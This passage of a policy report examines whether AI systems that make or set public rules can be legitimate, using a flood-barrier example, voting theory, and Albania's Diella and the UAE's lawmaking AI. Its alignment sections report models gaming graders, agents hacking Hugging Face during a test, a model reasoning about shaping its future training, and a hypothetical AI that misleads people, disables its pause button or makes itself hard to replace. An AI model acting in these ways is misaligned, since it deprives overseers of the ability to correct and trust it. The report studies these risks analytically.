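Danaher builds on Estlund's answer to the expert/boss fallacy, an acceptability requirement: nobody may rule unless all qualified points of view, meaning roughly all reasonable ones, could accept the justification for their power. Danaher takes this to mean that people must be able to understand the reasons behind a procedure. Experts may fail the test because they can't put what they know into words, or because the public couldn't follow them if they did. Algorithms seem even more likely to fail it, so Danaher argues:

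1. A legitimate procedure for making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves people less room to do either.
3. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

He concludes only that there is a threat, because he thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedures, and good results might be worth some loss of understanding.

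Amazon's warehouses illustrate the second premise. Software assigns each new item to any free shelf, so a kettle may sit beside a novel. Workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they couldn't keep track of the items without the software. Government software can be even harder to follow. Companies and agencies often keep it secret, machine learning produces rules that its own programmers can't interpret, and each new program depends on many older ones. Binns (2018) replies in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* that many systems use simpler models, such as decision trees, which people can interpret. That is true of much everyday software, but the AI planners that researchers have tested on tax policy are neural networks.

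The first premise is easier to resist. Estlund asks whether people could accept the justification for a power. Anyone can understand the justification that a machine has predicted floods better than any engineer for thirty years, even if nobody understands how it works. Danaher answers that citizens are moral equals, so those who must obey a system are entitled to examine and challenge the factors behind its success. He doesn't demand every detail, so residents might need to know that the machine measures damage by house prices, which favours rich districts, but not how it weighs ten thousand rainfall readings.

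People accept medicines that work for reasons nobody understands. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar explains why politics is usually different. Clinical trials can verify that a medicine works, patients have good reasons to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to recover. A government can't run a trial on the next century's floods, and no trial could determine how much the future should count.

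### Why Danaher doubts the remedies

Danaher doesn't think people should simply dismantle these systems. Smart grids make renewable energy more useful, and software can find tax evasion that an understaffed revenue office would miss. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can protect minorities from the hidden biases of human officials, though Danaher notes that programmers may build the same biases into the software.

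Danaher is also sceptical of attempts to restore public understanding while keeping the systems. European law already required human review of some automated decisions. But if nobody can interpret the system, a reviewer has little basis for judging its decisions. If only specialists can interpret it, the public has to trust them, which replaces rule by algorithm with rule by experts. Danaher had earlier suggested enhancing people's mental abilities with drugs or implants, but he now thinks even people at the limits of human ability couldn't follow a system that combines billions of data points. Citizens could film and record the authorities, but they would collect more evidence without understanding how the software used it.

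Citizens could also each have an AI to explain what the government's AI was doing, much like the delegates Hall proposes. Danaher compares this to chess teams of a person and a computer, in which top players could be poor partners because they kept second-guessing the machine. A citizen who learned to defer to her AI would understand no more than before. Danaher thinks a legal right to review might work if combined with some form of enhancement, but he is pessimistic.

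These remedies are all meant to help people keep up with a system that keeps making decisions. Danaher also considers allowing only systems that people can interpret, but expects this to lose some of the benefits. The loss may be small when the machine's job is to find a rule. Koster and colleagues, for example, turned their AI's behaviour into a short formula that worked about as well.

### Who owes the explanation

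Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, thinks Danaher has oversimplified the problem. He argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only through the violations of duties and rights it causes. If a minister conceals why she moved the barrier, for example, she fails to give residents the explanation she owes them, and they lose the chance to challenge her. But an algorithm doesn't seem to owe anybody anything in that sense. Volkov concludes that standards made for human rulers apply to algorithms with less force, and that critics of algocracy need new arguments.

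The natural response is that the duties belong to whoever put the machine in charge. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) treats legitimacy as a relation between people who hold power through an automated system and people subject to that power. Those who design, deploy and use the system all hold such power, so several people may have to justify it. Courts can take a similar approach. According to *The contractual vacuum* (2026), a court in The Hague ruled that a Dutch scheme for detecting welfare fraud violated the right to private life, partly because it was not transparent enough. Because the state had the duties, the judges didn't have to decide whether software has any.

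Volkov may be right about the machine, but that wouldn't help a government that installs one. His point has more force if nobody controls the machine any longer. Even then, the people who gave up control broke their duties at the time if they knew that nobody would be able to explain what came next, though a citizen in 2070 can't get an account from the parliament of 2030.

Responsibility can disappear when "many hands" build a system. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* recalls Helen Nissenbaum's warning that people then easily end up blaming the computer. Outsourcing makes this worse, because the public authority remains responsible while its contractors hold the information it needs to explain itself. Parliament would have to name in advance the official who answers for the machine, and make sure she could get the records.

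Lazar disagrees with Volkov more deeply, because he thinks openness is part of legitimacy itself. He imagines a town that secretly chooses 1,000 litter constables and keeps no record. None of them can prove her authority, so Lazar thinks the town has failed to give them any, even if they all behave perfectly. However, the constables lack proof of their appointment, which a machine appointed by parliament in a public vote would have even if nobody understood how it worked.

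### Justifying the whole system

Lazar thinks officials owe explanations mainly to the political community as a whole, so they don't have to explain every decision to the person it affects. A reasonably competent citizen must be able to tell whether officials are using their power properly, and an explanation of the whole system can be enough for that. For example, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme sent thousands of people demands to repay benefits. A lawsuit revealed that the scheme relied on averaging people's incomes, a method the government had no right to use. This discredited the scheme without anyone having to examine each demand.

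Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* (2025) criticises two popular kinds of explanation, one of which tells people what would have changed the result. A town refused a flood barrier might learn that it would have got one if 50 more houses had been at risk. The town could act on this, but it still couldn't judge whether the system was fair. The state would also gain power over what the town did next, which might even include building 50 houses on the flood plain.

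The other kind discloses how the model works. Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did this unusually well with software that helps them decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. They published much of their data and invited outside evaluations, which mainly helped people with the expertise to use what was disclosed. Researchers then disagreed about whether the software discriminated against black families or the poor, and the county never resolved the dispute through a democratic process.

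Pamuk would instead have officials give a system-level justification, defending in public the system's aims, how well its designers trained it to achieve them, and who gains and loses as a result. Citizens would judge the answers by standards they had chosen politically as well as by existing law. For flood defence, officials might have to say why the machine counts the value of houses rather than the number of residents, and which towns it leaves unprotected.

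Binns prefers a stricter standard, under which officials must appeal to values that nobody could reasonably reject. Pamuk objects that this leaves citizens too little to decide, and Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that such values can settle detailed questions. The discount rate supports their doubt, since reasonable people could defend 1% or 5% and share no principle for choosing between them. Estlund's requirement can still be met, because it concerns the right to decide, and people who disagree about the rate might all accept a vote as the way to choose it.

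### What an explanation cannot settle

Stone and Mittelstadt complain that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, or with fairness, accuracy, efficiency or expertise. Public acceptance doesn't show that a system is legitimate, since people admired Enron and Volkswagen until their misconduct came out. The other qualities concern how someone uses power and for what purpose, not who is entitled to it. Clear explanations don't create that entitlement either, just as explaining every investment to a friend wouldn't give you the right to manage his money.

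Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, explicitly uses "legitimacy" to mean what the public believes, and warns that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis. Where nobody can explain each decision, he would accept stable published principles, short letters giving reasons for serious decisions, and a predictable way to appeal. These measures would probably make people more willing to tolerate the machine, but Stone and Mittelstadt would still ask who had authorised it.

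Their most promising answer is democratic authorisation, which doesn't require voters to understand the technology. Parliament authorises insurance companies and limits what they may do, but it doesn't set each customer's premium. This answer is more favourable to a decision-making AI than Danaher's argument is, because parliament could likewise set specific limits on the AI's powers over flood defence and let it make the decisions about individual barriers.

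### One rule or thousands of decisions

Parliament can judge a proposed law without knowing how its author came up with it. It can also judge a rule that an AI found through a search nobody understands. If the AI proposes to reward ministers for the value of the damage their flood barriers prevent, members can debate the rule, test it on past floods and give their own reasons for passing it.

Suppose a barrier in the north would save 100 houses worth 4 units each, and one in the south would save 300 houses worth 1 unit each. The rule credits the northern barrier with 400 units and the southern one with 300, so it ranks the northern one first, although the southern one would save three times as many houses. Anyone who can multiply can see this before the rule takes effect and propose counting houses instead.

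A decision-making AI that chose the north might have done so for the same reason, or because the ground there was firmer. If it ruled on 5,000 projects and explained each decision clearly, a citizen reading full-time, at an hour per explanation, would need about two and a half years to finish. She might still miss a bias that showed up only in the totals. Auditors could find it with statistics, but the public would then depend on the auditors, as it did in Allegheny County.

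The search still matters because the AI may have had many adequate rules to choose from. Lazar points out that engineers may have several models that perform about equally well but treat particular people very differently. Likewise, hundreds of rules might get the same barriers built at the same cost, and the AI might propose the one that suits its maker. Nobody could detect this by reading that rule alone, so the agency should also publish the AI's objective and some of the rules it rejected.

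A decision-making AI could gain the same advantage by following a published rule, such as building every barrier whose benefits are at least twice its cost. And if a rule-setting AI secretly calculated a new reward for each minister every month, citizens would find the rewards no easier to understand than thousands of orders. But the designers of a rule-setting AI have a practical reason to keep its rules clear, because a minister can't respond to a reward she doesn't understand.

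### When people can read the rule but not its effects

Some published rules are too complex to follow. A rule with 20 yes-or-no conditions distinguishes more than a million kinds of case, and if only specialists can work out what it rewards, the public depends on experts again. Pamuk distinguishes such rules from those that people can follow but that make no sense to them. Suppose the AI found that barriers approved in March had lasted longest, and proposed a bonus for approving them in March. This rule is short and easy to read, but nobody could say why it was a good one. Parliament could reasonably reject it, even at the risk of ignoring a real pattern.

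Frequent changes to the rule cause a similar problem. If it changed every month, it would go through 240 versions before a reward came due in year 20. Abiri recommends a public log of changes, but this would help a journalist more than a voter with little time to read it. Most people would have to trust whoever made the changes, and the rule would have become another long series of decisions.

A readable rule also shows ministers how to exploit it. Where openness would let people cheat a system, Lazar suggests explaining it to the public's representatives instead. That might work for software that selects tax returns for auditing, but ministers have to know about a reward for it to motivate them.

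Even a simple, stable rule can have unexpected effects. When the UK government cancelled school-leaving exams during the pandemic, it predicted students' grades with an algorithm, based partly on their schools' past results and their rank within the school. The algorithm involved no machine learning. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Pamuk notes that the algorithm broke no law. But the government's explanations let the public trace the results to its wish to limit grade inflation. After protests, the head of the exam regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

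Students found out what the algorithm had done to them as soon as their grades arrived, but the effects of a flood rule could stay hidden for decades. Suppose the rule rewards the minister for damage prevented behind her barrier, and the barrier pushes the water into the next town. Once somebody noticed, parliament could subtract damage elsewhere from future rewards. But if it had guaranteed payment under the original test, it would still owe this minister her 44 units.

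## Whose values the machine would serve, and whether it would keep to them

An AI could overlook damage to the next town without malice if nobody had told it to count that damage. Calling the machine "benevolent" doesn't prevent such mistakes. Its makers have to give it an objective, a quantity to maximise, and whoever chooses the objective decides whose interests count. Researchers use the term "value alignment" for making an AI pursue what people value. Even if everyone agreed on the objective, the machine might not keep to it.

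### What different objectives would do with the barrier

Suppose the flood barrier costs 100 units and prevents 400 units of damage in a city in year 20, as before, but now also pushes water into a village, causing 50 units of damage there. A decision-making AI would order whatever its objective favoured, and a rule-setting AI would reward ministers for choosing it, so the choice of objective matters in both cases.

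An AI trained to win votes, like Koster and colleagues' first one, might leave the barrier unbuilt if most voters lived inland and noticed only the cost. If most lived in the city, it would favour the barrier and could ignore the village, which has too few voters to affect the result. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that a simple majority rule risks this "tyranny of the majority", and that researchers also have to decide which people to ask. Language models have the same problem, because developers often train them on people's ratings of their answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the model does not learn society's preferences if the raters are contractors who don't resemble the public. Neither votes nor ratings include people who are not yet born.

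An AI that maximised total welfare, measured in money, would favour the barrier. The benefit in year 20 falls from 400 to 350, which is worth about 194 today at a 3% discount rate, so the country still gains 94. But the AI would have no reason to compensate the villagers, because moving money from the city to the village leaves the total unchanged. No mathematical result requires this objective. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a method that makes it easy to build other social aims into an AI, with examples that include people's real preferences about kidney allocation and food donations.

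If the AI's objective were to serve the interests of future people, it might use a discount rate close to zero. A project that yields 1 unit a year forever is worth about 33 units today at a discount rate of 3%, but 1,000 units at 0.1%. At the lower rate, the AI could make people alive now pay 900 units for the project, even if they were poorer than their descendants would be.

The AI would also have to decide which future people to count. A barrier might allow the city to grow and lead to the birth of people who would otherwise never have existed. Totalism holds that every additional happy life makes the world better. Critical-level theories count an additional life as a gain only if it goes well enough, and on many person-affecting views, creating a happy person benefits nobody. Bentham's Bulldog notes that the best possible world according to totalism could be actively bad according to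 a critical-level theory. An instruction to "serve future generations" therefore doesn't settle whether the AI should fill the flood plain with housing.

An AI could instead aim at what people would want after reflection. It might conclude that inland voters would support the barrier if they thought harder about the damage, and so favour the barrier despite their objections. That would wrong anyone who had already thought hard and still disagreed.

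### Protecting people's options

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI that would try to give people the power to reach many different goals, whichever ones they turned out to have. This avoids having to guess people's preferences, which change and are hard to infer from behaviour.

For each person, the AI estimates the probability *V* that she could reach each possible goal if she tried, allowing for her mistakes and for what other people are likely to do. In the version that Heitzig and Potham tested, it squares these probabilities and adds up the squares to get *X*. Her power in bits is log₂ *X*. Someone who can be sure of reaching any one of eight goals has an *X* of 8, or 3 bits of power. Squaring gives more weight to reliable options, so someone with a 50% chance of reaching any one of four goals has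 an *X* of only 1, or zero bits.

The AI compares situations by adding up 1/*X* for everyone and prefers the lowest total, which it can reduce most by helping people who have few options. Suppose the barrier increases a city resident's secure options from 2 to 8, while the tax that pays for it reduces an inland taxpayer's from 8 to 7. The resident's 1/*X* falls by 0.375 and the taxpayer's rises by about 0.018. The AI would favour the barrier as long as there were fewer than 21 taxpayers for each resident.

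The formula gives the villagers only limited protection. If the flood leaves a villager with one option instead of two, her 1/*X* rises by 0.5. Heitzig and Potham chose the formula so that no gain to one other person who already has at least two options can make up for this. But the AI adds up gains across people, so two city residents whose 1/*X* each fell by 0.375 would outweigh her loss. The AI also ignores how much people care about an option. It would treat the harbour and the car park alike if each made one goal possible.

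Heitzig and Potham expect such an AI to share resources fairly and to hesitate before doing anything irreversible. In a simple model where people give the wrong command 10% of the time, it asks for confirmation twice before it obeys. They admit that it might mislead people about each other's behaviour when that would help them reach their goals, for example by telling residents that all their neighbours had agreed to pay. It might also disable its pause button if it judged its help valuable enough, which is alarming because voters are supposed to be able to suspend it.

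So far, they have tested the idea only in a small simulated grid with one robot, one person and a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The test included only one person, so it could not show how the robot would handle a conflict between a city and a village.

### Why combining preferences is a political choice

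It may seem fairer to let the AI combine everybody's preferences. Suppose three equally large groups rank a flood barrier, a restored salt marsh and a hospital:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| City residents | Barrier | Marsh | Hospital |
| Villagers | Marsh | Hospital | Barrier |
| Inland voters | Hospital | Barrier | Marsh |

Of the three groups, two prefer the barrier to the marsh, two prefer the marsh to the hospital, and two prefer the hospital to the barrier. The majority preferences form a cycle, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. If people vote on the barrier and the marsh first, and then compare the winner with the hospital, the hospital wins. If they start with the marsh and the hospital, the barrier wins.

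The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting rules can't escape such problems either. His theorem, which *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) sets out, covers rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for society, whatever rankings people hold. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does society.
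- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Each way around the theorem involves a choice. If people disagreed only about the height of the barrier, and each preferred heights closer to her favourite, majority voting would usually give a consistent answer. But somebody would first have to remove the marsh and the hospital from the list of options. An AI could also measure how strongly people feel, which rankings leave out, but it would then have to decide how many taxpayers' irritation equals one villager's lost home. Halpern and Micha (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argue that the mathematics of voting is useful because it exposes such assumptions. Citizens can then debate them, but they can't use a theorem to settle which condition to give up.

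### A will that nobody expressed

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues against relying on preferences at all. A record of people's choices does not show why they made them, so an addict looks the same as an enthusiast. The paper wants AI systems to work with a fuller description of people's values.

One method they recommend is the "moral graph". A language model interviews people about a difficult decision until they can name what they would pay attention to when making it. A resident who begins with "no more taxes" might end up talking about keeping her elderly neighbours nearby. Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one such value to another would have become wiser, and an algorithm uses these judgments to find the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought both the process and the result were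 fair, even if their own value had not won. However, the participants discussed questions such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion, and people may be less willing to accept a result they opposed if it means their village will be flooded.

Edelman and colleagues suggest that such methods could guide AI representatives. They worry that an AI working for a powerful company might get permits for a project that would displace many people, before those people can respond. An AI representative could work out what its constituents would approve in the new situation, negotiate for them within moments, and give reasons that people could check afterwards.

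But acting on people's extrapolated will is different from letting them vote. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 61% of voters would support the barrier, and the government cancels the referendum. The result is the same, but voters can no longer change their minds in the final week or vote no because they distrust the government. An election also counts the vote of someone who knows only the slogan, while the moral graph filters slogans out.

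Edelman and colleagues similarly object that AI representatives extrapolating only from past preferences lack accountability and treat preferences as fixed. A better understanding of people's values would improve the predictions, but it would not by itself let anyone dismiss the representative. Edelman and colleagues leave open how such agents could remain legitimate when they act too fast for people to supervise.

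The best reason to use these representatives is their speed, which matters little in decisions about a flood barrier. There is a better case for using them to represent the unborn, since the unborn have no votes that a prediction could replace. But people alive now would still have to decide how much weight to give the prediction against their own votes.

### Present values or improved ones

An AI that faithfully served today's values might keep serving them after people's values had changed. It could go on treating a salt marsh as wasteland decades after people had come to love it. Bentham's Bulldog compares locking in present values to the ancient Egyptians imposing theirs on every later society, and wants AIs to revise their values as they reflect.

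If there are objective moral truths, these AIs would follow them. If not, they would act as a parliament of the theories that people would hold after ideal reflection. In Bentham's Bulldog's example, totalists have 50% of the seats, supporters of a person-affecting view 30% and critical-level theorists 20%. But nobody has reflected ideally, so the AIs would have to estimate these shares. Under simple majority voting, estimating the totalists' share one percentage point higher would let them win every vote.

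Bentham's Bulldog also argues that people already have reason to follow the values they would reach on reflection. Someone about to drink from a glass has reason to stop if she would refuse it once she learned it was poisoned. The comparison works well when reflection corrects a factual mistake, such as a minister's belief that the ground is stable. It works less well when reflection changes what people care about, because the drinker already cares about not being poisoned. If an AI concluded that the villagers should give up their homes to wading birds, they could accept all its facts and still not care about its conclusion.

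Bentham's Bulldog replies that values will change anyway, and that people already leave the future to descendants who will disagree with them. But those descendants will change their values by arguing with each other, and can change them back. An advisory AI could reflect on values and present its arguments to voters. It would probably persuade fewer people than Bentham's Bulldog would like, but voters would decide for themselves whether to change the country's values.

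### Goodhart's law, twice

Whichever objective people choose, they have to turn it into something a machine can measure. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Edelman and colleagues give the example of schools, where political pressure directs attention to standardised test scores, and policy debates then focus on raising the scores instead of educating creative citizens.

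A rule-setting AI faces this problem twice. First, the minister can game its rule. If her reward depends on the value of the damage her barrier prevents, she can let developers build 100 houses worth 4 units each behind it. Without the barrier, a flood that would have destroyed 400 units of property would now destroy 800. Her barrier appears to prevent twice as much damage, although it is no stronger and more people will be in danger if it fails. She might also get help from an AI, since Tacchetti and colleagues point out that someone could train one specifically to disrupt rules another AI had designed.

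The AI can also game its own measure of success without being dishonest. Suppose it tests 1,000 possible rules in a simulation. Each rule is really worth 100 units, but each estimate has a random error, typically about 20 units in either direction. The rule that looks best will seem to be worth about 165, because the AI has picked the one with the largest upward error. Testing more rules makes the overestimate larger.

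The two kinds of gaming can reinforce each other. If the AI's makers judge it by the total damage prevented, the minister's new houses raise its score too, so its training gives it no incentive to close the loophole. It would be safer for auditors to judge the AI by a measure it does not use to reward the minister, such as the number of people who lose their homes.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a partial remedy in which the AI favours options with good scores but doesn't always choose the best one. At the setting they tested, it is 32 times as likely to choose an option as one that scores twice as badly. This limits the harm from maximising a faulty measure, but the AI still prefers options that score well on it.

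### What current models do

OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it works out what its grader rewards and adjusts its behaviour to match. Versions of several leading models, saved during training, explicitly reasoned about what the grader would reward.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed mainly motivated by learning how the scoring worked. Many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks. An AI that sets flood policy is in a very different position, but an impossible target, such as no flood damage at all, might similarly lead it to interfere with the figures.

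An AI might also resist later attempts to correct its objective. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe a model that occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its conduct in training will shape later models. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to preserve them. If parliament retrained the flood AI to count damage in the village, such a model could behave as required until training ended and then go back to ignoring the village.

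This evidence makes trust in a machine's good intentions a poor basis for giving it power, though it doesn't show that every AI would betray its objective. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm and so restricts what its models can reach during research. Better training may help. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes a technique from the company Goodfire that uses signals inside a model to reward it for solving a problem in the right way. Goodfire has tested the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones.

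### Which machine fails more safely

Suppose a country has 50 regional ministers, and a fault in its AI leads it to favour barriers on unstable ground. If the AI makes the decisions itself, it orders 50 bad barriers. If it only sets the rules, it offers ministers a reward for building them, and each minister has a 30% chance of noticing the problem and refusing. On average, the country then gets 35 bad barriers, and parliament can tell from the 15 refusals that something is wrong. If the ministers decide one after another, parliament might repeal the rule before most of them have started building.

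However, ministers will refuse only if they can see the fault and care about it. A minister whose barrier floods a village in another region loses nothing by building it, so she would give no warning. A bad rule also affects every minister at once. Fifty ministers left to themselves would make many mistakes, but probably not the same one. A decision-making AI can also repeat an error 50 times, but if it orders one barrier at a time, people can stop it when the first one cracks. Parliament could get the same protection against a bad rule by introducing it in a few regions first.

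An AI with hidden aims would be more dangerous than a faulty one. If it made the decisions, it could make itself hard to replace by ordering pumps and sensors that only it could operate. If it adjusted ministers' rewards every month, it could pay them to buy the same equipment. If parliament instead publishes a fixed formula for rewards and switches off the AI that found it, the AI's aims can do harm only through a flaw already in the formula, and people can look for that flaw without the AI interfering. A rule-setting AI is therefore much safer than a decision-making AI if its rules stay fixed, but only slightly safer if it keeps changing them.

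### Whoever writes the objective

A machine that keeps perfectly to its objective is still dangerous if the wrong people write that objective. Someone who wanted to stop the flood barrier could raise the discount rate from 3% to 8%, which would make the barrier no longer worth building. The same change would stop similar barriers across the country, and would be much easier than persuading 50 ministers.

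Other objectives have similar weaknesses. Heitzig and Potham's objective requires someone to list the goals that people might have. If the list left out "staying in the village", the villagers could lose their homes without any measured loss of power. Edelman and colleagues warn that whoever controls how people understand words can capture an objective written in ordinary language. An instruction to "protect communities" could justify either building the barrier or saving the village from it.

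Whoever first writes the AI's values may also keep their influence for longer than anyone intends. OpenAI says the document that describes how its models should behave is meant to apply no more than three months ahead, and Anthropic expects its own version to change. But Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that what such documents require of today's models will strongly influence later, more powerful models. A company's early choices could therefore remain in the flood AI even after parliament believed it had replaced them.

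Bentham's Bulldog suggests that an international project could build the most powerful AIs, so that no single company or government controlled their aims. For a flood barrier, parliament could take the simpler step of writing the discount rate and a list of whose losses count into law, and requiring a public vote to change either. Lobbyists would then pressure parliament, but the villagers could see what the lobbyists were asking for and campaign against it.

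## What governments have tried and what citizens accept

Two governments have announced AI systems that resemble the ones this report discusses. In September 2025, Albania presented an AI "minister" that would award public contracts, which sounds like an AI that makes decisions. In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates approved a plan to use AI in drafting and revising laws, which is closer to an AI that sets rules. By late 2026, both governments described their systems as assistants to human officials, and both were still building them.

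### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the Albanian government's online services portal. By September, it had handled 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to government figures in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*.

That month, Prime Minister Edi Rama introduced Diella as a member of his new cabinet. A Reuters story in The Express Tribune (2025) reported that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, which Rama said would make them completely free of corruption. But *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (El País, 2026) quotes Rama as saying that the government was only asking Diella to process data quickly, not delegating final decisions to it. These accounts differ on whether Diella makes decisions or only advises.

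The legal basis for Diella was weak from the start. Two presidential decrees made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. When journalists asked President Bajram Begaj whether this violated the constitution, he did not call Diella's role a ministerial post, according to Courthouse News.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. As 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports, the judges held that the decrees were addressed only to Rama and set no general rule that the court could review. They described Diella as a data-processing tool with no legal personality or ability to act independently, so the constitutional rules about who may become a minister did not apply to it.

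Diella survived the challenge because it had no legal power. The majority added that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that the official who holds the power is always accountable for what the tool does. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) also reports that institutions must be able to suspend a system if somebody may have tampered with its data. The court set out these sensible limits in a case it dismissed without examining the merits, and one judge who agreed with the result thought the majority had gone beyond what the case required. Two other judges dissented, arguing that a minister must be a real person who can bear political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as one was more than a matter of image.

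There is little sign that Diella has awarded any contracts. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW that there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. In a speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, apparently in autumn 2026, Rama said the government was ready to start building its new electronic procurement system. Diella would check companies against more than 40 public registers and supervise the drafting of technical specifications, budget calculations and bid evaluation, but people would still make the decisions. In the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister set a target of bringing AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, apparently 2027.

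Human decisions may matter less than this suggests, because whoever writes a specification can often decide who wins the contract. If the specification for the flood barrier requires a pump that only one company makes, the official who signs the contract has no real choice of supplier.

Rama has also argued that technology has no friends and fears no reprisals. But people operate Diella, and prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed it of rigging other tenders in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that by August 2026 authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. Prosecutors had not yet indicted anyone, and the allegedly rigged tenders did not include Diella's own development, so the case doesn't show that anyone has corrupted Diella. It does show why an AI's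 lack of personal ties is not enough to prevent corruption. In *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* (2025), Kayser-Bril had warned that somebody could change the software's code or training data to favour certain bidders without leaving a trace. The government has promised that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but has not fully explained how it will oversee tenders.

Rama's own figures suggest that ordinary reforms can achieve a lot. He said in his speech that procedures without open competition fell from 31% of the total in 2012 to 2.4% the year before he spoke, when no one had yet started building the new system.

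### The United Arab Emirates' plan for its laws

The UAE Cabinet approved its plan in April 2025 and created a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run it. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the system would link federal and local laws to court rulings and public services, track every day how the laws affect people and the economy, and regularly suggest amendments. The government expected it to make lawmaking up to 70% faster.

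Such a system could in principle design incentives. It might detect that ministers had stopped commissioning flood barriers and propose raising their reward from 44 units to 50. Whether that made it a rule-setting AI would depend on who decided what to do with the proposal, and in the UAE's plan officials would decide. The Cabinet's secretariat published a white paper in January 2026 with the technology company Presight and the consultancy PwC. According to WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026), it describes a live digital model of the country's laws that would simulate the effects of amendments, and AI as an assistant to legislators, with humans making the decision at every critical point.

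On 20 November 2026, the Cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, said that the government was still developing the system. In Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026), Al Hammadi says the system will propose drafts for specialists to review, and the government hopes to offer it to public bodies, legislators and lawyers in 2027. The 70% figure was still a target.

Meeting that target could weaken the review. If a law took three months instead of the current ten, the same officials could pass more than three times as many laws in a year. But each draft would then get less than a third of the review time it gets now. Officials could still reject the AI's proposals, but they would have less opportunity to find out which ones they should reject.

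Al Hammadi also said that legislators should consider the interests of future generations. Measuring laws by their immediate effects could work against this. If a government built a flood barrier, for example, a system that tracked daily impact would detect the higher taxes and the traffic jams around the building site in the first year. The benefit would not appear in its data for twenty years, unless it also counted forecasts. An AI built this way could reproduce the short-termism it was meant to correct.

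The UAE is also a poor test of whether an AI that sets rules is compatible with democracy. Its Federal National Council mainly advises the government, and half of its members are appointed, so citizens have no parliament that could authorise or repeal the system on their behalf. A democracy could copy the software, but it would have to add this parliamentary control, which is the part a proceduralist cares about most.

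Neither Albania nor the UAE has produced evidence about how either kind of machine affects long-term problems. Albania's experience shows that a government can announce an AI system well before it has one that works. The UAE's plan describes an AI as central to the country's laws but gives it no power to enact them.

### How a system can spread without a vote

Both governments have nevertheless kept giving AI new work. Diella went from answering questions on a website to a place in the cabinet within eight months. Rama then announced that it would have 83 "children", assistants for members of parliament. Ukrainian News' *In Albania, "virtual minister" Diella will "give birth" to 83 AI assistants* reports that they would take notes, summarise debates that members had missed and prepare proposals. A member who relied on one could learn about a flood barrier from a summary written by the government's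 own software.

The UAE has moved faster. Its prime minister announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet and of the boards of all federal bodies and government companies from January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*. In April 2026, the Cabinet set a target of moving half of federal sectors, services and operations within two years to agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. The country still had no general law on AI that June, according to Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority*.

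Al Hammadi gave the example of an AI agent that processes trade licence applications and issues the licences. She said the applicant must be able to find out who is responsible and challenge a mistaken or biased decision. These are good safeguards, but issuing a licence is a decision, even if a minor one. A government can therefore insist that AI only assists its legislators while other AI decides thousands of individual cases.

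Each of these steps is small, and none requires an election or a referendum. They are the kind of change Kulveit and colleagues describe as gradual disempowerment. The Albanian ruling shows why such steps can be hard to challenge in court. The decrees gave Diella no legal power, so there was no transfer of power for the judges to strike down. But officials can come to depend on a system without legal power. The procurement office could eventually accept all of Diella's evaluations, even though the law would still describe them as advice.

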